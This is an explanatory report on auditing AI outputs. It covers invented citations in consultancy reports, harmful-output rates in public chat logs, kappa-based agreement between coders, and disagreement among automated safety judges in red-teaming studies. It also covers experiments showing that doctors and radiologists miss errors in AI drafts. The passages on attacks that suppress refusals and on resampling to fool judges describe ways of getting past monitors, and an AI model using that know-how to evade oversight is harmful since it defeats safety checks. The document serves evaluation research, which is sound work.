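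- PwC Middle East had published at least four reports with faulty or invented sources since 2024. One link still contained a tracking tag from ChatGPT's website, according to Kundu, in *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research*. PwC said it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations".

GPTZero benefits commercially from stories like these, so its judgement that a passage "reads" as AI-written deserves some scepticism. Its claims about sources are stronger because other people can check them, and the Financial Times confirmed the problems at PwC. GPTZero's count of the other 40 KPMG citations includes some that were misleading or too vague to verify, so not all of them were invented.

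Each firm should have checked its own sources, and KPMG's guidelines require staff to do so. The firms' public statements don't explain why nobody caught the errors. *AI Output* (Hom, 2026), an internal auditor's commentary on the accounting-firm cases, observes that human reviewers in some of them failed to notice that sources did not exist. Hom recommends opening every source for important work. This is sensible, but a tired reviewer with 45 footnotes may open only a few.

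Boies Schiller found Sullivan & Cromwell's mistakes within about ten days, while KPMG's report was public for around eight months before anyone found its errors. Opposing lawyers are paid to attack a court filing, but few people have any reason to check the footnotes in a consultancy's marketing. Until someone does, others can repeat the errors. The Canberra Times had cited EY's report in a news story, and chatbots with web search could pick up such claims just as they picked up false news stories.

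### How often it happens

Two public collections of conversations come fairly close to a sample not selected for harmfulness. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues released a million conversations between the public and 25 language models on a free website. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged about 5% of them. In *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish what they typed. At least one of two classifiers flagged about 10% of users' messages and about 7% of the chatbot's replies.

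These figures are higher than most people would expect for abuse, mainly because the classifiers also flagged other kinds of text. Much of the flagged text was sexual, which need not insult or threaten anyone. While building TET, Luong and colleagues found about 7 prompts with hateful answers for every 1,000 conversations, which gives a rough idea of the rate for abuse alone. That count comes from only one classifier and includes answers to people who were trying to get abuse.

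The users weren't typical either. Both services were free and didn't require a normal ChatGPT account, which probably attracted researchers, enthusiasts and people who wanted to avoid a ban. People using a chatbot at work presumably make fewer toxic requests. The models are also from 2023 and early 2024, and the audits described above found large changes in the same chatbots within months. OpenAI and Anthropic could calculate newer rates from their own logs, but their threat reports describe individual cases without giving the total number of conversations they were drawn from.

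Even a perfect log of a chatbot's outputs would not show which ones contain factual errors. A classifier can flag an insult from its wording, but it can't flag an invented court case that way because the case looks just like a real one. To find out how often a chatbot makes up citations, someone has to look up every source in a sample of its answers.

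## How an output audit is done and how far its judges agree

Suppose a university library offers students a chatbot that recommends articles, and the librarians want to know how often it invents one. They can't look up everything it has recommended, so they check a sample. They have to make several decisions that affect the result before anyone reads an answer.

### Stating the criterion and choosing the answers

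The librarians first need to write down what counts as an invented article. An article that no catalogue or publisher lists clearly counts. But the chatbot may also give the wrong year for a real article, or name a real one that has nothing to do with the question. Yang and colleagues counted invented and irrelevant references separately in their health audit, so readers can decide how much each matters.

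Auditors next decide which answers to check. A random sample of students' real questions shows how often students get an invented article. Auditors can also write their own prompts to test for a particular weakness, such as answers about obscure subjects, but the failure rate then applies only to prompts of that kind.

Some auditors deliberately collect hard cases. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of how safeguards fail, two people labelled 240 answers, chosen to over-represent those on which automated judges disagreed. Such a sample is good for testing the judges but, according to the study, can't be used to estimate the attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit harmful output that a judge counts as successful.

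The librarians should also record the date, the exact model version, the standing instructions and whether the chatbot could search the web. Copilot's handling of health disinformation reversed within twelve weeks, so an undated result is of little use. They need the same details for any automated judges, since developers update those too.

### Coding the answers

At least two people should code each answer, without seeing each other's verdicts. Modi and colleagues' two coders agreed on every chatbot answer, but full agreement is unusual. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of automated safety judges, two people disagreed on 29 of 200 answers.

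That study settled disagreements by using one designated coder's label, while the two coders in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* reconciled theirs. Reconciling takes longer, but it can reveal an unclear criterion that a fixed tie-break would hide. Even after reconciling, the coders put 108 of the 240 answers in a category for ambiguous or partial compliance, though the sample contained many hard cases.

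Coders should keep their original verdicts so they can calculate how well they agreed before any discussion. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers on which they agree. It can mislead when failures are rare, because two people who hardly ever flag anything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement.

Suppose two librarians check the same 100 answers, and each finds ten with an invented article:

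| | Second librarian: invented | Second librarian: genuine |
|---|---|---|
| First librarian: invented | 6 | 4 |
| First librarian: genuine | 4 | 86 |

They agree on 92 answers. If each had flagged 10% of the answers at random, both would have flagged 1% and both would have passed 81%, so they would have agreed 82% of the time. Kappa compares the agreement they achieved beyond chance with the most they could have achieved:

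kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.56, the librarians should find out why they disagreed on eight answers. Perhaps one of them searched only one catalogue.

A low kappa is often a reason to rewrite the criterion. In *LLMAuditor*, Amirizaniani, Yao and colleagues (2024) had two people rate whether reworded questions kept their original meaning. The raters' kappa was 0.46 in the first round. The team replaced the seven-point scale with a three-point one, described each point in words, and tried again on new questions. By the fourth round, kappa had reached 0.69.

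### Word lists, classifiers and language models as judges

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, compared the three main types of automated judge.

A word-list check searches the answer for fixed phrases. One comparison used a list of 37 phrases that suggest a refusal, such as "I cannot", and counted any answer without them as a successful attack. This check takes little compute, and anyone can repeat the result exactly. But the list also includes "never" and "is not", so a fake news story that says a minister "never" paid his taxes would count as a refusal.

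Classifiers such as Perspective learn from labelled examples. They can recognise harmful text that contains no listed phrase, but only the kinds of harm they were trained to find. Wan and colleagues also tried a toxicity classifier. It flagged 3 of 1,040 answers and missed all 48 that a person had labelled as successful attacks, most of which gave harmful instructions in polite language.

The third type of judge is a general-purpose language model prompted with the criterion to apply. Researchers can change the criterion by rewriting the prompt, without retraining the model. But two teams that both report using GPT-4o as a judge may have given it very different instructions.

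*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) proves an upper bound on a system's risk of unsafe output, but it defines that risk by the verdict of a classifier judging the outputs. The bound therefore doesn't count harmful answers that the classifier wrongly passes.

### Where researchers get their definitions of harm

Wan and colleagues searched six major collections of research papers in June 2025 and found 76 that red-teamed text-based language models. Sixty-six of them reported an attack success rate, which means little unless the reader knows what counted as success. Only 5 of the 76 developed their own definition of harm, while 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the model that judged the outputs, and 23 gave none. Some papers combined several approaches.

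Borrowing a classifier's definitions makes results easier to compare, but its categories may not match what the researchers want to measure. OpenAI's moderation classifier, for example, has no category for misinformation, so a team that used it to test for fake news could report a very low success rate even if the model wrote fake news on request.

### Eight judges on the same answers

To measure how much the choice of judge matters, Wan and colleagues collected answers to 520 harmful requests from two open-weight models, Llama 2 7B chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They attacked each model in two separate ways, by adding machine-generated text to the request and by altering the model to suppress refusals. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers from the added-text attack without seeing the automated verdicts, and counted 48 successes.

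The table shows how eight judges scored those answers. The last four are GPT-4o with different prompts.

| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal word list | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
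| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Llama 2 had the higher rate when the HarmBench classifier was the judge, but Llama 3 did when OpenAI Moderation was. By the human labels, the two models' rates were about equal (p = 0.66). After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between the models was statistically significant with OpenAI Moderation but not with the HarmBench classifier.

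Both gaps came largely from the judges' mistakes. HarmBench missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 successes, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers that the person did not count as successes, and the word list classed 32 of them as refusals. OpenAI Moderation scores the answer without the request, so it can flag a refusal that mentions bombs.

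A judge can also get the success rate right while misjudging individual answers. GPT-4o with the 1-to-5 scale missed 16 successes and wrongly counted 16 failures as successes, so it reported 48 successes, the same number as the person. A third of the answers it marked as successes were wrong, so it would be a poor tool for building a collection of harmful answers.

The success rate based on that judge's scores also depended on the cutoff, which was chosen after the answers had been scored. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave 4.6%, but counting only the maximum score, as some papers do, gave 1.3%. The cutoff barely changed the success rate for the 0-to-10 judge, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 10.

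The kappas show why percentage agreement isn't enough to assess a judge. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the person on 960 of the 1,040 answers, or 92%, but a judge that called every answer harmless would have agreed on 95%. In *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 also agreed with people on 92% of answers, but its kappa was 0.82. People had labelled 64% of those answers unsafe, so a judge that called every answer safe would have agreed with them on at most 36%.

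### One person's labels

One person assigned the human labels in Wan and colleagues' comparison, so we can't know how often a second person would have agreed. The researchers treat the labels as a reference point, not as the truth. They also acknowledge that a labeler can't always verify an answer. A programmer can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented fact about an unfamiliar country.

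The labels also depend on the criterion for success. For requests about weapons or hacking, an answer counted as a success if it provided steps, even steps that would not work. For fake news, the story had to be plausible enough to cause harm. One model, asked for fake news, wrote an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged the story for violence, while two other judges treated it as parody. Someone with a stricter view of fake news could reasonably have counted it as a success.

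The best judge's kappa of 0.81 therefore measures its agreement with one person who applied one rule. A judge whose prompt contained a different rule might have agreed better with someone else. Two safety experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) agreed with each other less, with a kappa of 0.69, though on a different set of answers.

The main finding doesn't depend on perfect labels, because the eight judges disagreed on identical text. It is limited, though, because the study used two old models and one set of English prompts. Large differences appeared whichever judge was used. All eight judges rated the attack that alters the model as more successful than the other, by 58 to 91 percentage points. Small differences between models, like many of those on leaderboards, are less trustworthy.

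### Checking an automated judge against people

An audit that relies on an automated judge should test it on answers that people have labelled. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows how to do this when harmful answers are rare. The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with human labels on 100 answers it had judged unsafe and 100 it had judged safe. People agreed with 99 of the unsafe verdicts, but they considered 13 of the answers judged safe to be unsafe.

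The study describes its reported rates as mild underestimates. Whether the error is mild depends on how many answers the judge flags. If r is the share of answers it flags:

true rate = r × (share of flagged answers that are harmful) + (1 − r) × (share of passed answers that are harmful)

If the judge flags 60% of answers, the true rate of harmful answers is 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.13, or about 65%. But if it flags only 10%, the true rate is about 22%, more than twice the flagged rate. Both calculations assume that 99% of flagged answers and 13% of passed answers are harmful. For a safer model, the share of harmful answers among those passed would probably be lower, so auditors should repeat the check on each model they test.

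Newer models aren't always better judges. In the same test, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93% of answers and the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 on 82%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found errors in the opposite direction. The study attacked four open-weight models, used a judge called StrongREJECT to pick out answers that seemed harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. People considered only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages, but the counts are clear.) At that rate, if the judge reported a 50% success rate, people would confirm only about 11% of attempts as successes.

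Some attacks make this problem worse. One tries each request up to 10,000 times and keeps the answer that a judge rates as most harmful. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers would flag about 10 in 10,000, so the attack could appear to succeed against a model that never wrote anything harmful.

The study also found that four other judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. This is compatible with the 93% agreement above because the test included only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals. The result is good evidence that judges struggle with difficult answers from attacked models, but much weaker evidence about how they do on a typical chatbot's everyday answers. People labelled none of the answers that StrongREJECT had judged harmless, so the study can't show how many harmful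 answers StrongREJECT missed.

### Sending only disputed answers to a person

Auditors can combine automated judges with human reading by accepting the verdict when several judges agree and sending the rest to a person. Wan and colleagues' data show how this might work. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They split on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes.

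A person who read only those 112 answers would have done 11% of the work, which at a minute per answer takes less than two hours instead of more than seventeen. The audit would have counted 49 successes (39 that the person found and 10 that every judge accepted), compared with 48 from reading every answer.

The totals are so close partly because errors cancel out. The 928 answers that nobody would have read included nine successes. Llama Guard 3 missed only three successes overall, so at most three of the nine were among the 918 unanimous rejections. The other six to nine were among the ten unanimous acceptances, so one to four of those ten were false alarms.

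A single judge would have done almost as well here. Llama Guard 3 flagged 65 answers, 45 of which were successes, so a person could have found 94% of the successes by reading those 65. But the auditors could not have known which judge to trust until someone had labelled the answers.

Triage also saves less when judges disagree more. On the attack that alters the model, the judges' highest and lowest success rates were 25 points apart for Llama 2 and 31 points apart for Llama 3, so the judges must have disagreed on at least 28% of those answers across both models.

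The bigger risk is a harmful answer that every judge passes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* includes ten answers that people labelled harmful but the automated judge was confident were safe. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which are much stronger models, each caught only one of the ten, the same one. Of nine harmful answers that the first judge was unsure about, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight. A stronger judge can help with cases that a weaker one finds difficult, but it may also miss harmful answers that the weaker one confidently passes. Ten answers are too few to measure how often this happens.

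Auditors can look for shared blind spots by having a person read a random sample of the unanimous rejections, but a small sample gives limited reassurance. If a person read 100 of the 918 rejections and found no successes, there could still be as many as about 27 in the whole group, by the rule of three.

In published tests, people often review very few of the answers. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) tested 31 models and had three language models vote on each answer. People saw only the answers that had no majority or were flagged as uncertain. Three votes between two options always produce a majority unless a judge fails to vote. An answer that two judges considered safe and one considered unsafe would therefore count as safe, and no person would read it unless it was flagged as uncertain.

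### Reporting the rate and repeating the audit

Suppose the librarians check a random sample of 200 answers and find that 12 contain an invented article. The rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5% to 10.2%. They should publish the interval, the criterion, the kappa and the raw counts.

Readers can check an audit's error rates when it reports raw counts. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports that its automated judge had a false negative rate of 9.6% and so missed 1 in 10 violations. But that rate is the 26 missed violations divided by all 270 answers in the check, when it should be divided by the number of violations. The study's other figures imply about 195 violations, so the judge missed about 13% of them. The difference is small here, but the same mistake could make a very poor judge look good if violations were rare.

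Auditors also have to repeat an audit when the developer changes the model, the standing instructions or the search tool. If the librarians checked 200 new answers after an update and found 6 with invented articles, the rate would have halved to 3%. The new interval would run from 1.4% to 6.4%, so the improvement could easily be luck. Reusing some of the old questions would help them tell whether the chatbot had improved or the new questions were easier.

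### Tools that help people audit

Auditors who write their own prompts have to think of ways a model might fail. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, built AdaTest++, a tool to help with this. A language model suggests tests, the tool runs them on the model under audit, and a person marks each result as a pass, a fail or "Not Sure". The tool puts unsure cases in a separate folder, because people's idea of a failure often changes as they see more examples. It also shows the number of passes and failures for each topic, so the auditor can decide where to look next.

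The researchers watched six experts use an early version and turned their strategies into templates for less experienced auditors. One template produces sentences such as "the movie was as thrilling as watching paint dry". This is a good test for software that sorts reviews into positive and negative, because it contains a positive word but is clearly a complaint.

People then used the tool to audit GPT-3 and a Microsoft sentiment classifier, and together they found failures on 26 topics. Rastogi (2023), in *Supporting Human-LLM collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, reports that users found a new failure about every minute and a new topic every five to ten minutes. These figures measure how quickly people can find failures in two old systems, not how often the systems fail.

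LLMAuditor, from Amirizaniani and colleagues, needs less human work. One language model rewords each question five ways, and the model under audit answers all five versions. If the answers conflict, something may be wrong. People check the instructions for rewording but don't have to read every answer.

The method works only if the new versions mean the same thing as the original question. One original question was about which major cities get more international arrivals than Paris. A reworded version was about the most popular tourist destinations in Europe apart from Paris, which has a different correct answer, so a model could answer both correctly and still look inconsistent. The researchers required 80% of the new versions to be sufficiently relevant, but accepted their final instructions at 78%.

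The LLMAuditor paper tested its method on three models with questions from TruthfulQA and counted 331, 316 and 278 failures. One person who used AdaTest++ counted 340, 371 and 314. The paper takes the similar totals as a sign that LLMAuditor is reliable, but the two methods could have flagged different answers. Calculating kappa between the two methods would have been a much better test. LLMAuditor's totals also include the errors of the automated judge that produced them.

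*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a post about programs that carry out audits, describes two problems these programs are meant to address. Audits take a lot of researchers' time, and auditors can't easily tell whether they have found everything. For the second problem, the post describes exercises in which one team builds a model with a known flaw and another team audits it. The librarians could similarly add ten answers with made-up articles to their sample and count how many the coders catch.

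### Three layers of auditing

Checking outputs is only part of what an audit can cover. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, propose three layers:

- A governance audit examines the company that develops and distributes the model.
- A model audit examines the model itself after pre-training and before release.
- An application audit examines a product built on the model.

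They argue that the three kinds of audit have to work together, with the results of each informing the others. Several failures described earlier support this. According to xAI, Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 came from a change in its standing instructions, so an audit of the underlying model would probably have missed the problem. An application audit could have caught it, and a governance audit could have shown who at xAI had to approve such a change and what tests they had to run first.

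The layers also help assign responsibility. If the library's chatbot invents articles, the cause could be the model or the library's decision to switch off web search. A model audit by the developer can't cover every such decision, because the developer doesn't know what its customers will build.

### Whether companies should audit themselves

Mökander and colleagues define auditing as a systematic and independent process, and say that independence makes an evaluation more objective. By that definition, a company's tests of its own model are not an audit, yet companies do much of the testing before release themselves.

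In *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, Shieh and Monroe-White (2025) reviewed ten published self-audits by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic and found 23 evaluations related to social bias and discrimination. Seventeen were built around a hostile user, prompts meant to provoke a biased answer, or openly harmful material. They argue that this approach leaves out most real use, in which people mean no harm but may still get a harmful answer.

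One of their examples is a request for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one. A model wrote about John, the best student in his Spanish class, who helps Maria, a recent arrival from Mexico. Someone reading only that story might see nothing wrong. The problem appears when a model repeatedly gives struggling students Latin American names, a pattern that an audit will miss if it scores each answer separately.

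They also found that companies depended on each other's judges, often indirectly. Anthropic's self-audit used conversations labeled for toxicity by OpenAI's classifier, and OpenAI's self-audit used prompts scored by Google's Perspective. An error in one company's classifier can therefore affect another company's safety claims.

The review is good evidence of a gap in tests for bias, but it doesn't cover everything companies test, and the audits date from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3. The red-teaming results showed that tests with hostile users are also necessary, but it is fair to criticize companies for doing too few tests without hostile users.

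Companies have advantages in auditing their own models because they can test them before release, read the logs and switch off a filter to see what effect it has. Outsiders such as Modi and colleagues could do none of this. Outside auditors can also have commercial interests. NewsGuard and GPTZero, for example, both sell products related to the problems they report.

An outside auditor's interests can bias a test, but that bias is easier to correct for when other people can repeat the test. Nobody outside a company can repeat a test on its private logs, and the company decides which results to publish. Giving independent auditors access to logs and unreleased models would solve much of this problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that it is important for companies like his to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems.

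Giving auditors access doesn't settle who chooses and pays them or what happens when they find a problem, and Mökander and colleagues leave those questions open. Menz and colleagues faced the last question when the developers of the failing chatbots did not acknowledge their reports.

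## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch bad outputs

A person can check things that a filter can't. Suppose a chatbot drafts a message advising a patient to take ibuprofen for a sore knee. A filter would find nothing to block, but the patient's doctor may remember that he takes a blood thinner and that ibuprofen would raise his risk of bleeding. A human reviewer can also be held responsible for what is sent. The Louisiana judge who found false quotations in a brief could fine the lawyer who had filed it, but not Claude.

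Human review sometimes works very well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But these notes are easier to check than medical advice drafted by a language model, because the reviewer only has to know what was said, not what the right advice would be.

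### Doctors reviewing drafted messages

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help doctors with their inboxes, for example by drafting replies to patients. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested in *npj Digital Medicine* whether doctors catch the errors in such drafts. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 drafts in a simulated exercise. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

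- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 physicians would catch four errors in AI-generated drafts. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

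Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty messages without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that judged its doctors' reviewing by counting edits would record these as successful reviews. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that a lack of edits can mean either good drafts or careless reviewers.

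The study had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so we can't tell how many of these mistakes the drafts caused. A doctor who read the child's symptoms without a draft might also have suspected a stomach bug. People also miss planted errors in other people's writing. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

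Doctors may be more careful with real patients than they were in the exercise. But four of the 18 drafts were faulty, which is a lot, and Biro and colleagues note that people become more complacent as a tool becomes more reliable. Doctors whose drafts are almost always right may check them even less.

### Physicians given wrong advice

The physicians in Biro's study only had to approve or change a text. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested physicians who made diagnoses themselves with advice from a model. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians got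 the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group given unchanged advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with errors averaged 73.3%. Statistical adjustment widened the gap to 14 percentage points. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

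These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the second group came with correct advice. If the physicians in that group did as well as the first group on those three cases, they averaged only about 62% on the three with wrong advice.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the second group's lower scores to automation bias, but their design can't separate that bias from the effect of losing correct advice. The first group had correct advice on every case, which probably helped. A physician in the second group who spotted a bad recommendation, ignored it and worked alone would have lost that help, and might have scored lower without showing any automation bias. A third group with no advice would have distinguished the two explanations. The trial is good evidence that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice, but it doesn't show how much worse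 wrong advice is than none.

An earlier experiment on mammograms is more convincing on this point. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to make the product seem credible, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

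| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even inexperienced radiologists would surely get more than a fifth of mammograms right on their own, so many of them must have followed the wrong suggestion. Experience helped a lot, though the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The suggestions were categories rather than written arguments. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that a language model's fluent, confident prose makes automation bias worse, but found no direct test of this.

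### Readers judging true and false posts

The health audits did not establish whether people believe a chatbot's disinformation more readily than a person's. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) tested this in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*. They collected real tweets on 11 subjects, including vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth, and had GPT-3 write others, for a final set of 220, half of them true. They asked 697 people, mostly from English-speaking countries, whether each tweet they saw was true and whether a person or an AI had written it.

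| | Written by people | Written by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| True tweets judged true | 72% | 84% |
| False tweets judged false | 92% | 89% |

False tweets from GPT-3 deceived people 11% of the time, compared with 8% for false tweets from real users. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0032), but Spitale and colleagues call it small, and the paper's title makes it sound more dramatic than it is. GPT-3's advantage was four times as large for true tweets.

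Readers caught about nine in ten false tweets, while Biro's physicians caught about one in three errors, but the tasks were very different. The tweet readers knew they were taking a quiz about disinformation, and many of the claims were old myths that a reader can reject without looking anything up. The physicians had messages to send, and the errors concerned individual patients. The tweet study is therefore a poor guide to how many people would catch an invented court case, since they couldn't detect it from general knowledge.

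The readers also rejected 22% of the true tweets. A reviewer who is suspicious of everything will catch most falsehoods but will also reject a lot of accurate text.

Participants could not tell whether a person or GPT-3 had written the tweets. They guessed correctly half the time, no better than chance, and took most of GPT-3's tweets for human writing. So a newspaper can't ask its editors to check AI-written submissions more carefully unless the contributors say which ones those are. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and newer models write more fluently, so their output is unlikely to be easier to spot. Earlier experiments on longer texts gave similar results. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* cites work by Kreps and colleagues in which readers found AI-generated news articles at least as credible as human-written ones.

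### The work of reviewing

Ohde and colleagues, writing in *NEJM AI*, object that reviewing a model's text is a burden and encourages automation bias. These problems make each other worse because careful checking uses up the time the model was supposed to save, and a reviewer who wants to save that time has to check less.

Several recent studies support the first half of this objection. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a randomised pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 eye doctors wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients. Eight edited drafts from a language model and nine wrote from scratch. Editing saved an average of 59 seconds per discharge summary, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 151 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost. The doctors who edited drafts took longer on referral letters.

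Clinicians in a breast surgery department had to correct errors in 40% of the AI-generated patient histories, and *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* could not establish that the tool reduced their mental effort. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that in real use the drafts nearly always needed editing and measured time savings were inconsistent. Many clinicians still felt less burdened. In Biro's study, 80% of physicians also reported a lighter mental workload, perhaps partly because they weren't checking the AI's output.

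Reviewers can also make a correct output worse. Medical Economics reports that people tend to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that highly trained experts do this most. It cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* reports that when one group of researchers looked into disagreements between an AI system and the people who extracted quality data from hospital records, nearly half turned out to be human errors. These findings are consistent with the evidence on automation bias, since a doctor who judges drafts by how familiar they sound may both accept wrong ones and reject correct ones.

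### Green's objection to mandatory oversight

The researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms (Green, 2021). He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that requiring it can do harm, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for the damage.

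Green's argument about government algorithms also applies to chatbots. Suppose a hospital would normally reject a tool whose drafts contain serious errors 2% of the time. It adopts the tool anyway because doctors will review every draft, and it assumes they will catch 90% of the errors, leaving errors in 0.2% of the messages that patients receive. If the doctors catch only a third, as Biro's did, the real figure is about 1.3%, more than six times as high. When an error harms a patient, the hospital can blame the doctor who sent the message.

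The hospital still has reason to keep the review, since catching a third of the errors is better than catching none. The mistake was to rely on a catch rate that nobody had measured. Green's remedy would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification. A private company could most easily copy the evidence requirement, by slipping a few known errors into its reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

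### Highlighting doubtful passages

One way to raise the catch rate is to show reviewers where to look. Researchers from MIT and the consultancy Accenture tested this with 140 of Accenture's research professionals, a number that Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, gives. Each participant wrote two summaries of company profiles and could use as much or as little of a ChatGPT draft as they liked. As MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* explains, the researchers randomly assigned them to three versions of the draft:

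- The first version had no highlighting.
- The second marked statements that were probably wrong in orange, and listed in blue anything in the prompt that the draft had left out.
- The third also marked text that matched known sources in purple.

People with no highlighting missed 31% more errors on the first summary than those with error marking, and 10% more on the second. They noticed only 17% of the omissions, compared with 54% for the second version and 48% for the third. Omissions are hard to spot because nothing on the page is wrong, which may also explain why so few of Biro's physicians noticed that a reply had left out the signs of an emergency.

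Marking the reliable text as well seems to have been a mistake. People with all three colours took 43% longer than the control group on the first summary and 61% longer on the second, and found no more omissions than people with two colours. The extra time people took with two colours was not statistically significant, but each group had fewer than 50 people, so the study could have missed a moderate slowdown.

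The main weakness is that the highlighting tool did not exist. The researchers placed the marks using software and human judgement, so the marks were probably much better than those of a real tool, which has to find errors by itself. A real tool would miss some errors, and reviewers might assume that unmarked text had already been checked. The researchers left some errors unmarked to test people's attention, but the published figures don't separate these from the marked errors.

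People also didn't learn much from the marks. All three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the kinds of error to look for. The researchers see this as a sign of overconfidence. It may also mean that the benefit came from the marks themselves and would disappear if they were removed.

### Second opinions from other models

Another aid for reviewers is a language model that checks the outputs. In an early experiment in 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them.

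A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a simpler aid with 72 physicians with AI training. Its design resembled Qazi's, with six written cases, optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 and deliberate errors in three of the recommendations, but here both groups got the errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged the verdicts of three models from different families. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

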